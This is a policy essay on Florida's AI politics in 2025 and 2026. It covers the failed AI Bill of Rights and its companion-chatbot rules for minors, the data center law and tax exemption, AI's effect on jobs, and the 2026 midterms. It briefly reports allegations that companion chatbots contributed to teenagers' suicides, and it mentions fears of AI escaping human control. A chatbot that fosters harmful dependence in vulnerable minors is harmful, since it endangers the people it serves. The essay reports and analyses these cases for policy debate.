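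It is also unclear whether the definition covered ChatGPT, which can remember users and hold long personal conversations, though many people use it mainly for work. This matters because children's use of it can change. Matthew Raine, whose 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide in April 2025, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that Adam first used ChatGPT for homework.

Other rules would have protected adults too. Nearly all chatbots would have had to give the hourly notice that they were not human. The bill would have barred AI companies from selling or disclosing users' personal information unless they first removed identifying details or federal law allowed it. It would also have banned the commercial use of a person's AI-generated likeness without consent. State and local agencies would have been barred from buying AI from companies based in seven countries, including China and Russia,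 or controlled by those countries' governments.

The attorney general's department could have sought up to $50,000 for each violation of the chatbot, notice or data rules. Under the children's rules, it would have had to show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly. The department could have given a company 45 days to fix a problem, but not if the company had willfully ignored a child's age. A child could also have recovered up to $10,000 from the platform. That is very little for a death, but the bill left other remedies in place, so a family could still have brought a wrongful death suit like Garcia's.

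### Two Senate votes and no House vote

The Senate passed SB 482 35 to 2 on March 4, 2026. The House version did not get a hearing in any of its four committees, according to WUSF's *Florida Senate approves 'AI Bill of Rights' as it remains halted* (2026). The Senate bill died when the session ended on March 13. DeSantis then put AI on the agenda of a special session in April. Senator Jason Brodeur refiled the bill as SB 2-D, and the Senate passed it 37 to 1 on April 28. It died in a House subcommittee the next day, according to the Florida Senate's *SB 2-D* (2026).

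House Speaker Daniel Perez, a Miami Republican, thought AI was a matter for the federal government. In March he said the White House would get involved "at the right time" to protect children. In April he said neither Trump's executive order nor the proposed federal legislation called on states to have "50 different proposals", according to *Florida's 'AI Bill of Rights'* (Caputo, 2026).

In April, Perez added the procedural reason that no House member had filed an AI bill before the special session. This explains little, because the House could have taken up the Senate's bill. DeSantis called it "typical political shenanigans".

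Politics was certainly involved. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Florida Speaker Kills DeSantis AI Safeguards Bill* that the White House had contacted Perez about opposing the bill. A week before the April vote, Perez won the endorsement of Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. But a source close to the House leadership said that Perez already opposed the bill on principle, and his House had been resisting most of DeSantis's ideas.

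Trump's order called for a preemption bill that was meant to spare state child safety laws, so Perez deferred to Washington more than the order asked him to. DeSantis's answer was that "big tech won't let Congress do anything", according to WPTV's *Advocates push Florida lawmakers to revive AI regulations after House blocks bill*. This explanation leaves out the disagreements in Congress over preemption, but he was right about the delay. In April, Perez expected Congress to act "soon", but it still has not passed a national AI law.

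Senator Erin Grall, a Republican who voted no both times, thought the bill was too weak. In March she tried to require schools to get a parent's permission before giving a child an AI learning tool, but the Senate let parents opt out instead. *Florida Senate Again Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Dead* (Costeines, 2026) reports that in April she said lawmakers would lead people to believe "we have taken meaningful action, and we actually haven't". That is fair to say of the twelve rights, but not of the chatbot rules, which carried duties and fines. Senator Don Gaetz cast the other vote against the bill in March.

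Sam Garrison, the Republican in line to succeed Perez as speaker, has said the state may have to act if the federal government does not. But the next regular session starts in March 2027, two months after DeSantis leaves office.

### Existing law, Democratic states and free speech

The bill's critics outside the legislature mostly thought it went too far. In *Governor DeSantis Should Champion AI Innovation*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Jamison (2025) argued that the problem is the misuse of AI, not AI itself. He pointed out that when cheap cars made bank robbery easier, governments improved policing rather than regulating the automobile. He would rather Florida encourage AI tools that catch predators and alert parents to danger.

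The comparison works for fraud or deepfakes, where a criminal uses the technology against someone else, but not for Setzer's case, because nobody was misusing the chatbot. If Garcia is right, the product itself caused the harm, and governments regulate cars to prevent such harm, with seat belt and crash safety rules. The alerts that Jamison wants to leave to the market also closely resemble those SB 482 would have required.

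A better argument for relying on existing law is that it had already produced some results. Garcia's suit survived a motion to dismiss and led to a settlement. In October 2025, with lawsuits mounting, Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats, which is stricter than SB 482's consent rule. But that policy came more than a year and a half after Setzer's death and applies to only one company, which can reverse it.

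Lawsuits by families can also fail for reasons unrelated to their merits. Jane Doe testified that Character.AI had forced her case into private arbitration, citing a contract her son had supposedly accepted at 15 that capped the company's liability at $100. SB 482 did not ban such contracts, but the attorney general's department could have sued anyway because it would not have been a party to them.

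Jamison also accused Florida of copying the "regulatory instincts" of Democratic states such as California and Colorado. California does require break reminders and notices for minors too, but that does not make them bad rules. Republican Texas and Utah also have AI disclosure laws, and Mitchell reports that the White House also pressed Utah, Missouri and Tennessee over their AI child safety bills.

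The free speech objections are more serious. *Mind the Gap*, a law review commentary by Martinez, notes that the bill raises unresolved questions about compelled speech, because the First Amendment limits a state's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. The notices that a chatbot is not human would probably survive. Since 1985 the Supreme Court has let states require businesses to disclose plain facts about what they sell, as long as the requirement is not unduly burdensome. A company could still argue that hourly reminders are excessive.

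The consent rule is more vulnerable. To follow it, a platform has to know which users are minors, and the bill prescribed no way to check. Lawmakers never settled how companies could verify ages without creating new privacy risks, according to FSU College of Law's *AI Governance*.

The Senate's analysts pointed to a June 2025 decision in which the Supreme Court upheld age checks for pornography sites in Texas. That precedent gives Florida limited help, because states may keep pornography from minors, but most of what a companion chatbot writes is lawful for them to read. The 11th Circuit's decisions letting Florida enforce HB 3, its social media law, are more useful because that law also requires some minors to get a parent's consent. But SB 482 would have extended that requirement to 16- and 17-year-olds, and its definition of a companion chatbot depends partly on whether the program asks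 about feelings. A challenger could argue that this definition makes SB 482 a rule about content, unlike HB 3, and ask the court to apply the stricter test.

The transcripts could also do harm. The bill gave parents access to every conversation, even a 17-year-old's, and made no exception for a teenager who had told a chatbot about abuse at home. An alert about suicidal thoughts intrudes much less and deals more directly with what happened to Setzer.

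### What Florida can do without the bill

A month after the bill failed for the second time, Attorney General Uthmeier sued OpenAI and Altman under existing Florida law. The state's claims include product liability, negligence and deceptive trade practices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT and that OpenAI assured parents it was safe for teenagers.

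Florida wants civil penalties and an order that would stop OpenAI from collecting certain data from children under 13 without a parent's consent. If it wins, it will get a small part of what SB 482 would have required of every companion chatbot company. The suit gives some support to the argument that existing law is enough, but the order would bind only OpenAI, and the consent rule would protect only children under 13 (Setzer was 14). The penalties are also generally lower, at up to $10,000 for each willful violation of the deceptive practices law, compared with $50,000 under the bill.

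Schools need the bill less, because Florida already regulates much of what they do with technology. Companies that supply online tools to schools may not sell students' information or use it for targeted advertising. Parents may object to classroom materials. Since 2024 the state has also offered districts grants for AI tutoring in grades 6 to 12, provided parents can see their children's exchanges with the AI, according to the Florida Senate analysis.

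SB 2-D would have extended parental access to AI learning tools in every public and private school, and guaranteed parents notice and a chance to opt out. It would also have kept children below grade 6 from using these tools unless school staff supervised them or they needed help with English or a disability. Without it, districts have adopted different tools and practices, and Miami-Dade, the state's largest district, already provides AI in its classrooms.

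## Jobs, data centers and exaggerated claims for AI

The AI Bill of Rights failed, but the data center bill that DeSantis proposed alongside it became law in May 2026. He argued for both partly on economic grounds. In January 2026 he warned lawmakers that AI could "leave many Americans out of work and with consumers footing the bill" for data centers' power, according to Insurance Journal. Florida has since acted on consumers' electricity costs. On jobs, DeSantis has offered training but very little regulation, and he had already vetoed a bill to study the problem.

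### White-collar jobs and trade schools

DeSantis thinks AI threatens office workers most, especially those just starting out. In summer 2025 he said AI was replacing some of the "grunt work" that new graduates do, according to WLOV. That November he gave accounting as an example (Costeines, 2025, *DeSantis Cautions Against Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Jobs*). In a May 2026 Milken Institute interview, *Building a Future-Ready Workforce*, he said that white-collar workers whose jobs could be automated were more at risk than "somebody who's got to go in and fix your pipes".

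Decent evidence supports the claim about new graduates. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used payroll records to track employment after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment fell 13 percent relative to less exposed work, while employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady. Yale's Budget Lab found no discernible disruption of the labor market as a whole in October 2025. The two findings are compatible because young workers in exposed jobs are a small part of the labor force. Both studies predate the much more capable AI systems of 2026, so they may understate the current effect.

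DeSantis's answer is vocational training. He told the Milken interviewer that Florida had doubled its apprenticeships, and that some students on the Space Coast leave high school with a certificate in aviation mechanics and go to work for SpaceX. Florida employers wanted more skilled tradespeople even before AI took off, so this is sensible advice for an 18-year-old whether or not DeSantis is right about AI. It helps a 45-year-old accountant with a mortgage much less. Robotics may also threaten jobs in the trades, and DeSantis named it among the technologies that excited him when he signed the data center bill that same month.

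The threat to jobs is one of DeSantis's reasons for distrusting AI, but the state rules he proposed in December 2025 would do little to protect them. The proposals would limit replacing people with AI only in licensed therapy and in decisions on insurance claims, which would not help an accountant, for example.

### The veto of HB 827

On June 30, 2025, DeSantis vetoed House Bill 827, which would have required Florida's commerce department to study each year how AI and automation were affecting jobs. Only one legislator had voted against the bill. DeSantis argued in his veto letter that such a report "would likely be obsolete by the time it was actually published", according to Turner's *Taking Issue with ‘Tech Overlords’*. The bill's sponsor, Representative Leonard Spencer, a Democrat, replied that the bill was meant to help the state understand AI's effects on the economy, not to regulate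 innovation.

DeSantis's objection has some merit when applied to a single report, but HB 827 called for annual ones. A series of figures can show which jobs are disappearing even if each figure is a year late. These reports would also have helped the state decide what to train people for.

He did not apply the same objection to data centers, a subject that is also changing quickly. The law he signed in 2026 requires an independent study of their effects on the economy, power costs and water, due by July 1, 2027.

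### How a data center can raise household bills

DeSantis has been consistent in his promise on electricity. In December 2025 he said Floridians should not pay "one dime more" for utilities because of AI, and in May 2026 he repeated the promise, using the phrase "one more red cent".

Electric utilities charge customers for what they spend on power plants and lines, plus a profit that regulators allow. A very large new customer can force a utility to build more plants and lines. Putterman (2026), in *FL governor’s race*, says a 15-megawatt data center uses about as much power as 12,000 to 15,000 homes. At that rate, a 100-megawatt center, the usual industry threshold for "hyperscale", uses about as much power as 80,000 to 100,000 homes.

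Suppose a utility with a million household customers spends $600 million on plants and lines for one data center, and that paying this off, with interest and profit, costs $60 million a year. If the center's ordinary rates bring in only $40 million of that, someone else has to pay the other $20 million. Spread over the households, that is $20 a year each. If the center closes early or never opens, the households could have to pay the whole $60 million, or $60 a year each. But a center that pays more than its own costs can lower household bills by helping to pay for equipment that everyone uses.

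The power demand of data centers was mostly a future problem in Florida when DeSantis took it up. Insurance Journal reported in January 2026 that the state's data centers used about as much power as 100,000 homes, compared with 3.3 million homes in Texas. One or two hyperscale centers could double Florida's use, so there was a good case for writing the rules early.

Household bills had other causes, though, including rate increases approved by the Public Service Commission, whose members DeSantis appoints. Consumer advocates complained that the increases put an unfair share of the electricity system's costs on residential customers, according to Man, in *DeSantis warns of dangers of AI*. The commission now has to decide what data centers pay.

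### What the legislature passed

In December 2025, DeSantis proposed data center rules that covered more than electricity. He wanted to bar state and local subsidies for data centers, let local governments refuse to host the centers, and add rules on setbacks, noise and foreign ownership, as Aton (2025) reported in *DeSantis calls for restricting data centers*. He also wanted to keep data centers out of agricultural areas, according to a Florida Phoenix story. FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida Gov. Ron DeSantis proposes 'Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights'* also lists protections for water.

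The Senate passed its version, SB 484, by 37 votes to 0 in February. According to Creative Loafing Tampa Bay, the House replaced the whole text after its members talked with the White House. The Senate accepted the rewrite 31 to 6 on the last day of the session (votes from the Florida Senate's *CS/CS/SB 484*, 2026), and DeSantis signed it on May 7. WUSF's *DeSantis signs bill adding regulations for 'hyper-scale' AI data centers* (2026) reports that he has called it both "watered down" and "a pretty strong first step".

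The strongest part concerns electricity. The Florida Legislature's *An act relating to data centers* (2026) requires utilities to set terms that "reasonably ensure" that any customer with peak demand of 50 megawatts or more pays the full cost of serving it, including new plants and lines. The commission may approve minimum charges, financial guarantees and fees for leaving early. In the example above, those measures would keep households from paying the $60 million if the center closed.

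The protection still has gaps. "Reasonably ensure" is weaker than "not one more red cent". The rule also doesn't cover rural cooperatives or city-owned utilities, including those in Jacksonville and Orlando, because Florida's legal definition of a public utility excludes them. Utilities had until October 1, 2026, to file their terms, and FSU College of Law's *Who Pays for the Grid?* points out that the commission's proceedings will help determine the terms large customers face.

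Still, a binding rule is better than the federal alternative so far. Trump said in January 2026 that tech companies must pay their own power costs, and DeSantis praised him for it. Several companies then agreed with the administration to pay for new power sources. Brown (2026) reports in *Trump-backed hopeful to succeed DeSantis unveils plan to protect local water, electricity* that it is unclear whether anyone could enforce those agreements.

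DeSantis had also imagined a power company reconnecting a data center before Fort Lauderdale after a hurricane. The law partly addresses this. No contract may stop a utility from cutting off a large customer to protect the grid or public safety, but the law does not require utilities to give homes priority.

A large data center needs a permit and a public hearing, and must use reclaimed water where that is practical. A center asking for at least 100,000 gallons a day must also submit a conservation plan. The centers that use the most water are far above that threshold and can use 1.8 billion gallons a year, or about 5 million a day. But a huge project in Fort Meade, which DeSantis's commerce secretary called "fundamentally flawed", was expected to use no more than 50,000 gallons a day, so it would not need a plan.

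The law's section on local power mostly confirms what cities and counties could already do under their planning and zoning laws. By July 2026 more than 20 Florida counties and municipalities had voted to reject major data centers, Brown reports, and others had banned them for at least a year. The law does not ban building data centers on farmland, so local officials decide that too. Local officials may also keep a company's plans secret for 12 months, which DeSantis had opposed, but they cannot extend that period for data centers.

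Business groups complained that the bill put permitting demands on data centers that other big industrial users do not face. Gulker, a critic writing in the Business Observer, likewise wanted governments to treat data centers like any other large project. The complaint is fair for the water rules but not for the electricity rules, which apply to any customer that needs 50 megawatts, including a steel mill.

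### The tax break DeSantis signed

DeSantis told the Ocala audience in November 2025 that the state should not subsidize AI. "Why would we subsidize something that could potentially, you know, cause problems for folks?" he asked. Early in 2026 he complained about tax abatements for data centers, FOX 35 Orlando reported.

But Florida already had such a tax break, which has exempted qualifying data centers from sales tax since 2017. It was due to close to new applicants in June 2027. On June 30, 2025, the day he vetoed the jobs study, DeSantis signed a bill that kept it open until June 2037, Putterman reports. The same bill raised the minimum size from 15 megawatts to 100, which excluded smaller new centers but kept the break for the hyperscale ones he now campaigns against.

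The extension was only a small part of a broad tax bill, and a Florida governor can veto individual items only in spending bills. DeSantis signed the bill five months before he made his case in Ocala against subsidies. But SB 484, his chance to undo the extension, does not address taxes, as Gulker noted.

The exemption covers equipment, construction materials and electricity, according to the tax lawyer James Sutton. Florida's sales tax is 6 percent, so a company saves $60 million for every $1 billion it spends on servers. Putterman cites a Tampa Bay Times report from June 2026 that put the cost to the state so far in the millions. Georgia's data center tax breaks, by comparison, cost more than $1 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, and the state's budget office expected that figure to nearly triple by 2027, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Data Surge* (2026). Georgia has attracted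 far more of the industry, but Florida's exemption would cost the state more if more hyperscale centers arrived.

Jay Collins, now DeSantis's lieutenant governor, defended the exemption as a state senator in 2025, saying it brought jobs and investment. DeSantis disputes the job numbers that supporters of data centers promote, and if he is right, Florida gets very little in return for the exemption.

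### Machines, people and an "age of darkness and deceit"

DeSantis has praised AI's uses in medical research and defense, but he objects to the idea that it should replace people. "It's one thing to use technology to enhance the human experience," he said in July 2025, and another "to have technology supplant the human experience".

He also rejects transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome human limits, perhaps by merging with machines. He argues on religious grounds that God gave rights to human beings, not to computers. Better AI could not refute this, because the argument depends on what a machine is rather than what it can do. Many people who do not share his faith would agree that a chatbot has no rights, and Idaho and Utah already deny AI legal personhood. But the argument does not settle which tasks people should hand over to machines, which is the subject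 of most of his proposals.

DeSantis's complaint about "consumer-facing slop" is weaker. In May 2026 he said that much of AI's power use went to it, but he gave no figures. The same data center can run a medical model and a joke video generator, so state limits on data centers would affect both.

Deepfakes were one of the dangers DeSantis had in mind when he warned of an "age of darkness and deceit" on December 4, 2025. Eleven days later he said it was "very hard to tell what's real or what's not real anymore". Deepfakes are a problem for self-government as well as for the people in the videos, because voters cannot hold a politician to a recording if they can't tell whether it is genuine.

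Florida law already offered some protection against deepfakes. Days before DeSantis's warning, a Miami jury found a blogger liable for defaming the rapper Megan Thee Stallion, who had accused the blogger of spreading a sexually explicit deepfake of her. The damages came to $75,000, and the case involved a new Florida law that allows suits over manipulated images, according to CBS News' *DeSantis working on AI legislation*. A lawsuit works when the victim can find the person responsible, but it is much less useful against an anonymous fake released two days before an election.

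DeSantis has come close to discussing loss of control, the fear that people will become unable to direct or stop advanced AI. In July 2025 he wanted to "prevent AI from taking over everything", according to Florida Politics. In December he said that "we cannot turn it all over to machines", and in March 2026 he wanted a way to "pull the plug". WUSF reported in May that he worried about what maturing AI would do to humanity.

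These remarks are too general to show whether he means an AI system that escapes human control or a society that relies too much on AI. His proposals don't address catastrophe or escape. His December list did not require developers to test their models for dangerous abilities or to prove that they could shut the models down. California and New York have gone further than Florida by regulating the safety practices of the largest developers.

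### "Wrong a lot of the time"

In summer 2025, DeSantis said that "artificial intelligence is wrong a lot of the time" within about a day of warning that it was taking entry-level jobs. This raises the question of why anyone would replace a worker with AI if it is so unreliable.

The two claims can both be true. An employer can save money by replacing workers with AI that makes mistakes, as long as the AI and the people checking it cost less than the workers did. If AI drafts the work of five junior accountants and makes mistakes in a tenth of it, a firm might keep one or two of the accountants to catch the mistakes. Junior staff are especially exposed because someone senior already checks their work. Employers can also misjudge the technology and cut jobs too early.

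In late 2026, though, "wrong a lot of the time" is out of date for many tasks. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored at gold-medal level on that year's problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high school students. AI systems have become much more capable since.

Rarer errors can still do damage, and that is now the better argument for DeSantis. In 2023 a federal judge fined two New York lawyers whose brief cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. A system that is usually right but sometimes makes things up is risky to use unchecked on someone's taxes or medical claim. That risk supports his proposal to stop insurers from denying claims based solely on an AI system's output, and it suggests that many firms will still need people to check the work. If AI becomes reliable enough to work unchecked, DeSantis's complaint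 about errors will lose its force, but his worry about jobs will become more serious.

### The 2026 midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026. At a press conference the next day, DeSantis said the result was "close to an extinction-level event" for his party in much of the country (Stanton, 2026, *Ron DeSantis issues dire prediction for GOP after stunning midterm defeat*). He said Republican campaigns had talked too much about transgender issues and too little about jobs, the economy and AI. He gave Democrats some credit for talking about AI rules and data center growth, according to EconoTimes' *DeSantis Says GOP Campaigns Missed Voters’ Economic and AI Concerns* (2026), which relays a Politico report.

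Data centers were an issue in the 2026 midterms. In May, seven in ten Americans told Gallup they opposed an AI data center in their community, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). In South Carolina, Annie Andrews ran ads against "Data Center Darline" and beat the Republican senator, Darline Graham, who had taken $4.5 million from the AI industry. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) also found that opposition to data centers helped shape key races and that well-funded pro-AI groups struggled to turn their money into wins.

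It is harder to say how many seats changed hands because of the issue. Newsweek had rated members of Congress on AI policy, and 13 of the first 15 House Republicans to lose were "boosters". That figure means little without the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats. Republicans in Congress lean toward supporting data centers, so heavy losses for the party were bound to include many boosters.

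DeSantis had given a different account in an interview on the eve of the election, when he blamed the Iran war, gasoline prices and the administration's handling of immigration enforcement, as Silverman (2026) reported in *DeSantis breaks with Trump as Democrats surge in Florida*. Two days later he said immigration enforcement had not been a major factor. A long war and expensive gasoline are enough to explain most of a midterm defeat. AI may well have decided some close races, but there is much better evidence that data centers, which candidates attacked in their ads, were the deciding issue than that the job losses DeSantis thinks AI will cause were.
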